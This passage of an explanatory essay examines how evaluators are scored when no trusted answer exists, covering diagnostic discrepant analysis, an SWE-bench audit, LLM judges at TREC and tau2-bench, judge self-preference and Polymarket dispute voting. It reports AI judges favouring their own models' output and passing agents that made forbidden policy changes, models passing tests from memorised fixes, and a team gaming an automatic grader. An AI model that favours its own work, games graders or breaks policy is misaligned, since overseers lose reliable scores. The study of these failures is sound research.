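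Other cases turn out differently. In a later paper, Hadgu worked through an example from the published literature and found clinically important overestimates of both figures. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) concluded that the bias is usually upward, and that its direction and size depend on how good each test is. Hadgu's editorial *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (2000) also endorsed McAdam's hypothetical example, in which the method raised the estimates markedly.

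Hadgu's main objection, which did not depend on the size of the bias, was that a new test should have no part in determining who has the disease. In discrepant analysis, the new test's result decides which specimens are rechecked, and so which patients can be reclassified. The equivalent for an operator grading its own evaluator is one-sided rechecking, where the evaluator's verdicts decide which cases are rechecked.

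The FDA kept the re-check and added to it. It says a company can apply the reference standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjust for the sampling. The code company could review its 228 disagreements and a random tenth of its 772 agreements. On average, the sample would contain 1.6 of the 16 shared errors, each counted as ten, which would lower the estimate from 85.6 to 84 percent. But a sample of that size gives only a rough correction. It has about an 18 percent chance of containing no shared errors, which would leave the estimate at 85.6 percent.

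If no acceptable reference standard exists, the FDA advises companies to report how closely two tests agree and to avoid the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity", because "two tests could agree and both be wrong".

Studies still differ in how they score disagreements between tests. In *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system*, a study of a test for eight sexually transmitted infections, the new test missed 16 of 44 samples that earlier tests had found positive for chlamydia. A third test supported the new result in six of those 16. The study reports a sensitivity of 34 out of 44, or 77 percent, which appears to count those six as infections that the new test detected. If they were truly negative, they should be removed from the infected group, which leaves 28 detected out of 38, or 74 percent. Counting one further infection that only the new test had picked up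 gives nearly the same result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes what follow-up of its disagreements found but leaves the original performance figures unchanged, so readers can see both the score and the reasons to think it is too low.

### Audits of AI benchmarks

Benchmark makers face the same choice when a capable model fails a problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used set of 500 programming problems drawn from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Here the tests are the evaluator, and the model's code is what they evaluate.

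OpenAI's audit covered 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team verified any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that were not in the description, such as a function with a particular name, and so rejected many working fixes. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. The other seven had various faults. OpenAI had built the set in 2024 from a larger pool, with three experts reviewing each candidate problem, so an earlier human review had let these faults through.

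The 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the full set, and that is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. The 59.4 percent rate can't be extended to all 500, because OpenAI chose problems its model had trouble with for the audit.

The sample is also unlikely to reveal tests that accept bad code. A model would pass such a test repeatedly, so the problem would tend to stay out of an audit of failures. If a model passed 400 of the 500 problems and reviewers credited half of the 100 failures as working fixes, its score would rise from 80 to 90 percent. But if the tests had also wrongly accepted 30 of the 400 passing solutions, the correct score would be 84 percent, and reviewers who examined only failures would miss those errors.

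After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It could have dropped the 82 faulty problems and recalculated scores instead. A model that had solved 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the faulty ones, would then have risen from 80 percent to 88 percent (369 of 418). A developer may have its own reasons for retiring a test, since doing so also removes a number customers can use to compare companies, but OpenAI did not gain a higher score from this audit.

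OpenAI also had evidence that some passes overstated the models' ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some problems. This shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how many passes depended on memory.

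In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, while saying it was not perfect. According to the news site Neuronfeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public problems.

### Criteria that move after the fact

Predictions in ordinary language give a grader much more room for interpretation than a programming test, which at least stays the same while engineers argue about it. Forecasters also often grade their own predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has done this, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, published a grading of its own predictions in February 2026 and updated it in July.

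A forecaster who grades their own predictions is evaluator, operator and grader at once. The prediction that "most programmers will use AI assistants by 2026" comes true more easily if trying one once counts as use than if use has to be daily. If 50 of 100 such predictions are right on any reading, 20 are wrong on any reading, and 30 depend on what a word meant, the forecaster can defend any score between 50 and 80 percent without misstating a fact. Graders with no stake in the result, such as the volunteers Stuart Armstrong recruited to assess Kurzweil's predictions, have less reason to prefer the favourable reading, but they still have to choose a reading unless the forecaster wrote down in advance what would count.

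Criteria can shift even under careful procedures. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied AI agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automatic evaluator's results. They agreed only 65 percent of the time on one of the questions, whether the agent had complied with company policy.

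Following a procedure set in advance, the labellers met once to clarify the criterion. They decided that a conversation was compliant if it ended in a state the policy allowed, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake. Each then relabelled all 120 conversations, and agreement rose to 74.2 percent.

Most of that improvement came from the new rule's leniency. Both annotators now chose "compliant" more often, and two people who favour the same answer will agree more often by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. With *p* for the observed agreement and *c* for the agreement expected by chance,

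kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. Chance agreement, calculated from these figures, rose from about 49 to about 63 percent.

The new rule is reasonable, but it also makes any agent look more compliant, so an operator could adopt it after seeing a poor score and publish the improved record. Im limited this risk by applying the rule to every conversation, holding only one such meeting, keeping the original labels, and fixing the final labels before comparing them with the evaluators' judgments.

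### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Without a trusted answer, an operator may instead report how often its evaluator gives the same ruling twice, which can be measured without a grader. In Im's study, GPT-4.1-mini judged each of 2,160 conversations twice and gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time.

But the judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 percent of the conversations. That scoring compares the company's database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

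The disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two was wrong, so both have to be compared with the human labels, which Im weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's scoring matched the humans on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 81.8 percent of the time. The judge matched them 58.4 percent of the time, barely more than the 56.8 percent it would have reached by always answering "yes." It wrongly passed 39.9 percent of conversations and wrongly failed 1.8 percent, a lopsided pattern of errors that it will reliably repeat.

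The results for policy compliance were worse. Im tested four automatic evaluators: the benchmark's scoring, the judge, the same judge given the company's policy document, and a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. They matched the human labels between 59.5 and 67.2 percent of the time. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched 68.8 percent, more than any of the four. With only 120 labelled conversations, the margin of error on the 68.8 percent figure runs from about 59 to 78 percent, so the study does not establish that the evaluators were worse than this strategy. An evaluator that always answers "compliant" would also agree with itself 100 percent of the time.

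The labels may be part of the problem, since the two annotators often disagreed about compliance. The judge's failures were clearer in 11 conversations where the annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against policy. The judge passed all 11, and passed them again when it was given the policy. The simple rule caught all 11, but it used the benchmark's specification of which tasks call for a change, which the judge did not have.

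A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11. When given the policy document, it passed none of them, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the humans had approved on every count. That version of the judge would have a perfect record if only forbidden changes were counted.

The human labels also have a weakness, since the two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. They settled 80 of the 360 labels by discussion, so Im repeated the comparison using only the labels they had agreed on before discussion. The judge still did worse than the benchmark's scoring at determining whether agents had handled requests correctly. The ranking of the evaluators on policy compliance changed, and Im makes no claim about which is best at judging it.

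## Graders that share the evaluator's errors

In the discrepant-analysis example, the contractors' mistakes were independent of the code judge's, so both were wrong on the same case only 16 times in 1,000. Assuming independence is hard to defend if the company replaces the contractors with a second AI model, or with the judge's own model under new instructions, because the same submission may well fool both the judge and the new grader.

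### What the overlap does to the score

Let *e* now be the share of cases that the evaluator gets wrong, *g* the share that the grader gets wrong, and *b* the share that both get wrong. Subtracting *e* and *g* from 1 removes the shared errors twice, so both are right in 1 − *e* − *g* + *b* of the cases. They also agree on the shared errors, which adds another *b*. The grader therefore reports

measured accuracy = 1 − *e* − *g* + 2*b*.

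The code judge is wrong in 16 percent of cases, and the contractors were wrong in 10 percent. The judge scored 77 percent with *b*, the share of cases that both the judge and the grader get wrong, at 1.6 percent. If a grader as accurate as the contractors made errors only on cases that the judge also gets wrong, *b* would be 10 percent and the same judge would score 94 percent.

If the engineer then resolves every disagreement correctly, the score becomes 1 − *e* + *b*, which is too high by *b*, the share of cases in which the grader and the evaluator make the same error.

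| Grader's errors | Both wrong | Measured accuracy | After re-checking disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84% | 84% |
| 10%, never with the judge's | 0% | 74% | 84% |
| 10%, independent of the judge's | 1.6% | 77.2% | 85.6% |
| 10%, half of them shared | 5% | 84% | 89% |
| 10%, all of them shared | 10% | 94% | 94% |
| 16%, the same cases as the judge's | 16% | 100% | 100% |

When the judge shares all the grader's errors, re-checking their disagreements changes nothing. The engineer finds that the judge was wrong in all 60, while the 100 shared errors stay among the 940 agreements. A random tenth of those agreements would contain about ten of the errors, so the FDA's advice to sample agreements works well here, as long as the engineer doesn't make the same mistakes.

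The first measurement is too high whenever the grader shares more than half of its errors with the evaluator. A less accurate grader can also produce a higher score, as the last row shows. An operator who tries several graders and keeps the one that agrees most with its evaluator may be choosing the one whose errors are most similar to the evaluator's. The ledger doesn't reveal this, because an evaluator that was wrong in 6 percent of cases would also score 94 percent with a perfect grader.

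### A judge inside the systems it grades

Researchers have measured this effect in search engines. A search system judges which passages are relevant to a query, so anyone who scores its results is grading those judgments. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, has traditionally used human assessors for this. In one part of TREC 2024, teams submitted systems that returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries.

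Unaided human assessors graded the results for 27 of the 301 queries. UMBRELA, an open-source judge that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, graded the results for all of them. Both graded passages on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and answers it). The organizers then converted the grades into nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the most relevant passages come first.

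Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, used UMBRELA's grades and human grades to rank 77 submissions from 19 teams. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so these rankings differed on five or six pairs out of 100. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for ranking systems. They were testing their own tool, but NIST's assessors supplied the human grades.

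Agreement was much weaker within single queries, where tau averaged 0.55. UMBRELA was also more lenient than the humans, which does little harm to a ranking if it is equally lenient to every system. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to have two people grade the same queries, so we don't know how much human graders would have disagreed with each other.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, used the same data to argue the opposite. They simulated what would happen if every team added UMBRELA to its own system. Each system sorted the passages it had found by UMBRELA's grades, keeping its original order for ties. They then scored the altered systems twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the humans'.

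Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA, close to a perfect ranking. Under the human grades the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. The two graders also agreed less about which systems were best:

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau, as submitted | Kendall's tau, with UMBRELA added |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
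| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The inflated scores are stronger evidence than the rankings, because a gap of more than 20 points is hard to attribute to a small sample of queries. A tau of −0.40 among five systems means the two graders disagreed about seven of ten pairs, based on 27 queries. They also disagreed considerably about the top 20 before anyone added UMBRELA, with a tau of 0.51, and adding it lowered tau only to 0.44. Shared errors may not explain all of the decline, since systems that all end with the same sorting step become more alike and harder to rank.

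The simulation had a real precedent in the 2024 round. A team called WaterlooClarke tried to exploit automatic grading by pooling results from 15 preliminary searches and having GPT-4o grade and order them. Its entry ranked fifth under UMBRELA, the automatic grader, and 28th under the human assessors. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would not have stopped it.

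But adding a judge to a search system can also improve it. In the simulation, sorting by UMBRELA's grades consistently raised the scores that humans gave. WaterlooClarke entered a second system that used an AI judge to reorder the results of the organizers' baseline, which moved the baseline from ninth to fourth place under the human grades. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to build the judge into their products, and human grades were needed to tell the real improvement from the illusory one.

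The two papers could reach opposite conclusions because few of the submitted systems contained an AI judge. The tau of 0.89 comes from systems that teams built before UMBRELA became the standard measure, and the simulation models what they might build afterwards. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues accept both results in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025). Their team included Clarke and also Nick Craswell, who had worked on the study that favored UMBRELA. They repeated the simulation and advise against using a judge if the same procedure, or a closely related one, may be part of the system under test. A customer reading the score will not know whether this is so, though an operator who owns both the judge and the system usually will.

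Human graders can also adopt a judge's errors if they see its rulings first. On another 30 queries, TREC's assessors edited UMBRELA's grades instead of grading from scratch, and tau within queries averaged 0.72. It averaged 0.62 where UMBRELA had only removed passages it graded irrelevant, and 0.55 where the assessors worked alone. The three groups used different queries, so the comparison is only suggestive, but incorporation bias would produce this pattern.

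### Favoring its own work

An AI judge may favor a model's output without being part of the system that produced it. A judge shows *self-preference* when it scores its own or related models' output higher than the quality warrants. Dietz and colleagues attribute this to judges giving higher scores to text that resembles what they would generate.

A high score for a judge's own model doesn't prove self-preference, because the model may simply be better. Suppose the code judge passes 85 percent of programs from the company's own coding model and 75 percent of a rival's. If 90 percent of the company's programs and 70 percent of the rival's are sound, a judge that passes 90 percent of sound programs and 40 percent of faulty ones, whoever wrote them, would produce exactly these figures. To find self-preference, the company would have to compare how often the judge passes programs from each model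 that the company knows to be faulty. If the judge passed 60 percent of the faulty programs from the company's model and 40 percent of the rival's, that would be self-preference.

The judge may also be lenient with everyone. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how to separate leniency from self-preference. Afrasyab, a physician, removed the second half of the last message from 50 medical conversations and had four AI models reply. A good reply would recognize that information was missing instead of answering confidently. Each model then judged all 200 replies, including its own. The table gives the share of replies each judge approved.

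| Replies by | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 approved 86 percent of its own replies, and the other judges approved 70 percent of them on average, a difference of 16 points. But GPT-5.5 also approved the other three models' replies at a rate about 5 points higher than the other judges did. Subtracting this leaves 11 points of extra approval for its own replies. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

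Afrasyab also ran a regression on the individual votes, with terms for the model that replied, the judge, and whether both came from the same company. GPT-5.5's odds of approving a reply were about 1.7 times as high when the reply was its own, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.9 to 3.9, so it is consistent with no effect. Across all four companies, the odds were about 1.4 times as high, with an interval from 1.2 to 1.8. Afrasyab then tried all 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models, treating each pair as if it were related. The true pairing gave the strongest effect, for a p-value of 0.04, the lowest this test can produce with four judges.

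This is moderate evidence from a small study, and Afrasyab added the panel of judges and the regression after the original plan. Still, the choice of judges affected a ranking. GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest rate of overconfident replies when it was the only judge but the third-lowest with all four judges, and it stayed third when Afrasyab removed any one of them.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualCrime*, found no self-preference. In their simulation, eight AI models played criminals, and four AI judges estimated the probability that each action would succeed. The appendix compares the judges on 374 actions that all of them had scored. With *r* for judge *J*'s average score for model *A*, and *m* for that judge's average over all eight models, the excess is

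(*r* − *m*) − the average of (*r* − *m*) for the same model under the other three judges.

For example, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6 scored its own actions 3.3 points above its average for all models. The other judges scored the same actions 4.1 points above their averages, so the excess was −0.8 points. In the five of 32 combinations that paired a judge with a model from its own company, the excess ranged from −2.1 to +4.6 points and, based on the paper's table of scores, averaged about −0.2. In the other 27, it ranged from −6.5 to +5.1.

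Five pairs cannot rule out a small effect, and results can easily fall inside a range that wide. The formula is also slightly more conservative than Afrasyab's, because it includes a judge's own model in that judge's average. It would give GPT-5.5 an excess of 8 points in the medical study instead of 11, but that difference is too small to explain the null result. The task may matter more, since a judge's taste in prose has less influence on estimating whether a burglary would work than on judging a reply to a patient.

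Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models choose the better of two answers, which removes general leniency because one answer has to win. On 100 open-ended prompts, the models' scores for themselves ranged from 21 percent below the other judges' average to 56 percent above it, in relative terms. On 500 prompts from a public benchmark, they ranged from 38 percent below, for GPT-4o, to 90 percent above, for a small model called GLM-4-flash. GLM-4-flash won 34 percent of comparisons by its own judgment and 18 percent by the other judges'.

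All three studies measure self-preference against other AI judges, not against known answers. If a model is unusually good at something the other judges fail to notice, these methods will count its accurate high scores for itself as bias. They also cannot detect a bias that all the judges share, as the *UDA* paper acknowledges. Afrasyab had two independent clinicians rate 50 of the replies, but only about a dozen came from each model, too few to show whether GPT-5.5's extra approvals were mistakes. The results also vary too much between models and tasks for an operator to apply a published correction.

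### When a ranking survives a faulty judge

A judge with many errors can still put subjects in the right order if it treats them all alike. The pass rate from the first example can be rewritten as

(1 − sensitivity) + *s* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where *s* is again the share of sound submissions. For the code judge this is 0.4 + 0.5*s*. A coding model with more sound submissions always has a higher expected pass rate, even though the rate itself may be far from the truth. The multiplier, 0.5, is the measure that Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts, and the ranking is correct as long as it is above zero.

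In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. With two score levels and unlimited data, one judge is enough to rank the subjects correctly if its error rates are the same for every subject and it gives low scores more often to bad work than to good. If each judge's error rates are the same for every subject except itself, two judges and at least four subjects are enough. In both cases, the scores don't show how good the subjects really are, no matter how many judges the operator adds.

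Self-preference breaks the condition. Suppose 70 percent of the programs from the company's own model are sound, compared with 80 percent of a rival's. The judge passes 90 percent of the sound programs from each model, but it wrongly passes 60 percent of the company's faulty programs and only 40 percent of the rival's. The company's model then has a pass rate of 81 percent and the rival's has 80 percent, so the weaker model ranks higher.

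With three or more score levels, a ranking can fail even if the judge is perfectly consistent. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 3 might give model A a 1 for 40 percent of its answers, a 2 for 20 percent and a 3 for 40 percent, and give model B a 2 every time. If the judge's only mistake is giving a 2 to one in five answers that deserve a 3, model A's true average is 2.1. If its only mistake is giving a 2 to one in five answers that deserve a 1, A's true average is 1.9. Model B's is 2.0 in both cases. The scores alone cannot show which model is better, and collecting more of them will not help.

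Vossler and colleagues respond by stating their assumptions about the judge as probabilities and testing how the ranking changes when those assumptions change. They also bar each judge from scoring models of its own family. This helps compare subjects, but an operator who wants to publish an accuracy figure for its evaluator still needs cases with trusted answers.

### Measuring shared errors

If an operator has trusted answers for a sample of cases, it can count how often the evaluator and the grader are both wrong on the same case. The cause of these shared errors is harder to determine, because some cases are difficult for everyone.

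Suppose 200 of the thousand submissions are hard. The code judge gets 100 of these wrong, along with 60 of the other 800. An unrelated grader gets 80 of the hard ones and 20 of the others wrong. If their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on about 40 hard submissions and one or two easy ones. That is about 4 percent of all submissions, compared with 1.6 percent if their errors were independent across the whole set. This raises the judge's measured accuracy from 77 to 82 percent, even though the judge and the grader have only the submissions in common.

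Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, try to remove this effect of difficulty. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology. For each pair of models, they used the other 16 to estimate how hard each question was and how likely each of the two was to fail a question that hard. Their first index is the average over all questions of

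*a*^*w* × (*Y*₁*Y*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂).

Here *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are 1 if that model was wrong and 0 if it was right, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' estimated chances of failing, and *a* is the share of the other models that answered correctly. If two models each have a 10 percent chance of failing a question, and their failures are unrelated, they should both fail it 1 percent of the time. The index counts any excess. The exponent *w* gives more weight to easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising. A second index measures how often two models that both fail choose the same wrong option, after allowing for how likely the other models were to choose each option.

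The researchers then tested whether these indices predict how reliable a judge is. They used three of the models as judges and calculated what share of the answers each judge accepted from each model were correct. On a separate set of 1,000 law and business questions, judges did worse by this measure with models whose errors resembled their own. The correlation was 0.51 for the first index and 0.52 for the second. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46.

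Some of the correlation could reflect weak models rather than shared errors, because the share of accepted answers that are correct also falls when a model is weaker. The same code judge's passes are right 90 percent of the time when 80 percent of submissions are correct, but only 69 percent of the time when half are. The mathematics result for the first index also depends on the exponent *w*. It is 0.44 when *w* is 1, but 0.03 when *w* is 0 and 0.28 when *w* is 2, and neither of the last two is statistically significant.

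Adjusting for difficulty is appropriate when testing whether two models are related, but not when correcting a track record. Shared errors inflate the score by the same amount whether they come from common training or from hard cases. An operator could truthfully report that its evaluator and grader show no unusual dependence after this adjustment and still publish a score several points too high.

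### Judges from another family

The usual remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. They warn that some bias may remain because the families' training data overlap. They prefer a majority vote among several models, excluding any judge related to the system being tested.

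Using a grader from a different model family should reduce self-preference and prevent a system from being graded by its own component. It does less to reduce errors that the families share, and Kuai and colleagues found many. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on the same questions more often than question difficulty explained, and so did Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. The study found fewer such links between models with public weights and those without. It does not identify the cause, though similar training data or methods could produce this pattern.

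Shared errors limit how accurate a panel's majority vote can be. If three graders are each wrong in 10 percent of cases, independently, the majority will be wrong in 2.8 percent. If all three get the same 6 percent of cases wrong and only their remaining errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 6.5 percent, and adding more graders with the same weakness cannot bring this below 6 percent.

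The medical study used judges from four model families. Its stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 replies. If we take the clinician as correct, GPT-5.5 wrongly approved 17 of those 24, Claude 16, Gemini 12 and Grok 9. Had these errors been independent, all four judges would have approved about two of the rejected replies. They approved eight, which is about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four approved. Agreement among the judges was still informative, since the clinician accepted 74 percent of those 31 replies, compared with 52 percent of all 50.

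The clinician can also make mistakes. A second, independent clinician was more lenient, accepting 84 percent of the same 31 replies, and the two clinicians agreed on only 74 percent of the full sample. Some of the eight replies may have been acceptable, and others may have been hard for any judge. Even so, the study provides no evidence that a larger panel is automatically better. Unanimous voting matched the stricter clinician about as well as Grok alone did, and both did better than approving a reply whenever at least two judges approved it, although the margins of error overlap.

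Combining judges did help in other studies. The method in *UDA* pulls each judge's scores toward the average of all the judges, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. Kuai and colleagues combined three judges by majority vote and got 84.7 percent of verdicts right. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1 percent. Reducing the weight of judges whose errors resembled those of the other judges or the model under test brought it to 88.2 percent, so nearly all the gain came from knowing which judges were accurate, which required questions with known answers.

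If an operator with a mixed panel asks a human only about the cases on which the judges disagree, the human will not see the errors that all the judges share. In the medical study, the four judges disagreed about 13 of the 50 replies. A clinician who reviewed only those 13 would have seen none of the eight replies that all four judges had wrongly approved.

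## When the record shapes later rulings

So far, the evaluator has ruled as it saw fit and the operator has scored the rulings afterwards, but evaluators also respond to scores. A reviewer who loses work after a month of low scores has a reason to give rulings the grader will mark correct, and training an AI model on scores pushes it the same way. If the grader is mistaken, the rulings can get worse while the track record improves.

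### Agreeing with the majority

Suppose the code company hires a panel of reviewers, has no trusted answers, and counts a ruling as right if it matches the majority. One reviewer is 90 percent sure that a submission is faulty, but the fault is subtle, and she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will pass it. She then has a 20 percent chance of adding a "right" ruling to her record if she fails the submission and an 80 percent chance if she passes it. With a grader who knew the truth, her chances would be 90 percent for failing it and 10 percent for passing it.

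Her best choice under this rule is always the ruling she expects from the majority. Her own reading of the code matters only as a clue to what the others will say. Checking a few cases against the truth may not be enough to change this. If the company checks a random share *k* of submissions and uses the majority for the rest, failing the faulty submission is the better choice only when

0.9*k* + 0.2(1 − *k*) > 0.1*k* + 0.8(1 − *k*),

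which requires *k* to be more than three sevenths, or about 43 percent. The company could check fewer submissions if it gave each checked one more weight.

When reviewers are scored on how often they match the majority, they can improve their records by copying one another, even though this makes the panel less accurate. Suppose three reviewers each err independently in 16 percent of cases. Each matches the majority 87 percent of the time, and the majority is right 93 percent of the time. If two of them learn to predict the third reviewer's rulings and copy them, all three will match the majority every time, but the majority will be right only 84 percent of the time.

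Figure-skating judges have worked under a similar rule. Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, built a model in which judges avoid unusual scores because they are themselves assessed on how closely they match the rest of the panel. Lee (2008), in *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation*, tested for this in scores from the 2001 to 2003 World Championships and found that judges adjusted their scores to reach a target level of agreement.

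Judges who watch the same performance would agree to some extent anyway. But a working paper by Lee also describes a natural experiment in which the spread of scores depended on how the sport assessed its judges. This is harder to attribute to what the judges saw on the ice, unless something else about the competitions changed at the same time. Lee concludes that agreement may not be a good way to judge whether an evaluation system is valid.

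### Votes that settle bets

Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, settles disputes by majority agreement. Each market has written rules, and after the event anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, which CoinDesk (2025) put at $750. The proposal stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If the dispute goes to a vote, holders of a digital token called UMA decide it, and those with more tokens have more votes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) estimates that challengers dispute about 1.5 percent of proposals made through UMA's system. Voters commit to their votes in secret and reveal them later, and those who vote incorrectly lose tokens.

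In practice, an incorrect vote is a minority vote. UMA penalizes voters in the minority, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal investigation. The penalty pushes voters toward the outcome they expect to win, which will be the correct one only if they expect the others to vote correctly. The article omits this condition and says that the penalty pushes them toward the correct outcome. Secret voting prevents voters from copying a running total, but they debate each dispute on the chat service Discord and can often guess which side is ahead.

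In March 2025, a Polymarket market held about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. Neither government had announced an agreement, but between 24 and 25 March the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent, and it settled as "yes". ForkLog, citing the journalist Colin Wu, reported that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. Under a simple majority rule, someone with a quarter of the votes wins if just over a third of the remaining votes go the same way. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket acknowledged that the result had gone against its users' expectations but did not refund them.

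The Journal's analysis suggests that such votes are often open to influence. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. The reporters could link at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year (more than 300), at least one voter had bet on the outcome. The true share is probably higher, because most voters are anonymous. But a voter with a bet may hold too few tokens to affect the result, so the analysis does not show how many results these voters changed. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

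A voter known as Scout, who bets on disputed markets, defended the practice to the Journal, saying that voters with nothing at stake spend five minutes at most on a dispute, while bettors have a reason to research it. Bettors may well work harder, but they also stand to gain from finding arguments for the side they backed. Mint's report also describes a trader who lost $567 when 87 percent of the tokens went to the reading that a cease-fire between Israel and Lebanon covered the militant group Hezbollah. A majority of that size is weaker evidence when each voter is penalized for dissenting than it would be if the voters had judged the matter independently.

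A dispute in June 2026 shows how the penalty could discourage an honest vote. Traders on Polymarket had bet on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. One side held that the date of the sale determined the result, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*. Polymarket pointed out in its bulletin that nothing had confirmed the sale before the deadline. The price of a "yes" contract fell below one cent, so traders thought "yes" had less than a 1 percent chance. A token holder who sincerely believed that the sale counted could see from the price that voting "yes" would probably mean a penalty.

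Trading in that market had exceeded $60 million. Later that month, a larger dispute began over a $345 million market on peace with Iran. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the dispute was over whether an interim agreement met the requirement of a "permanent" peace.

Polymarket's staff decided disputes in its early years. It moved the task to UMA in early 2022, when it settled with the US derivatives regulator. This separated the operator from the grader, but it allowed people with bets to become graders. Reform since the 2025 dispute has been limited. Polymarket often clarifies a market's rules to prevent a dispute, and in rare cases it overrules a vote. Its founder promised improvements in March 2026 without giving details. In April UMA.rocks, a group that votes with other people's pooled tokens, fired Scout from its voting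 committee over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies. As of the Journal's report in May, no rule stopped token holders from voting on markets they had bet on. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket trades up to 25 September, still describes disputes as decided by a vote of token holders.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) notes that UMA's system relies on well-motivated participants, and that a small group could decide the outcome if voting power is concentrated or turnout is low. Buying enough tokens to control every vote might cost more than any bet could return, and UMA's designers meant this to deter attacks. But someone who already holds many tokens can keep them after the vote, so influencing one result may cost much less than the tokens did.

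### Scoring without an answer

Economists have tried to design scores that reward honest rulings even when nobody knows the right answers. *Peer prediction* does this by comparing evaluators with one another. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) credits the idea to Miller and colleagues, whose 2005 method required the operator to know in advance how different people's observations were related. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) names Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004 as the first method without this requirement. Prelec's method asks people for their own answers and for predictions of other people's.

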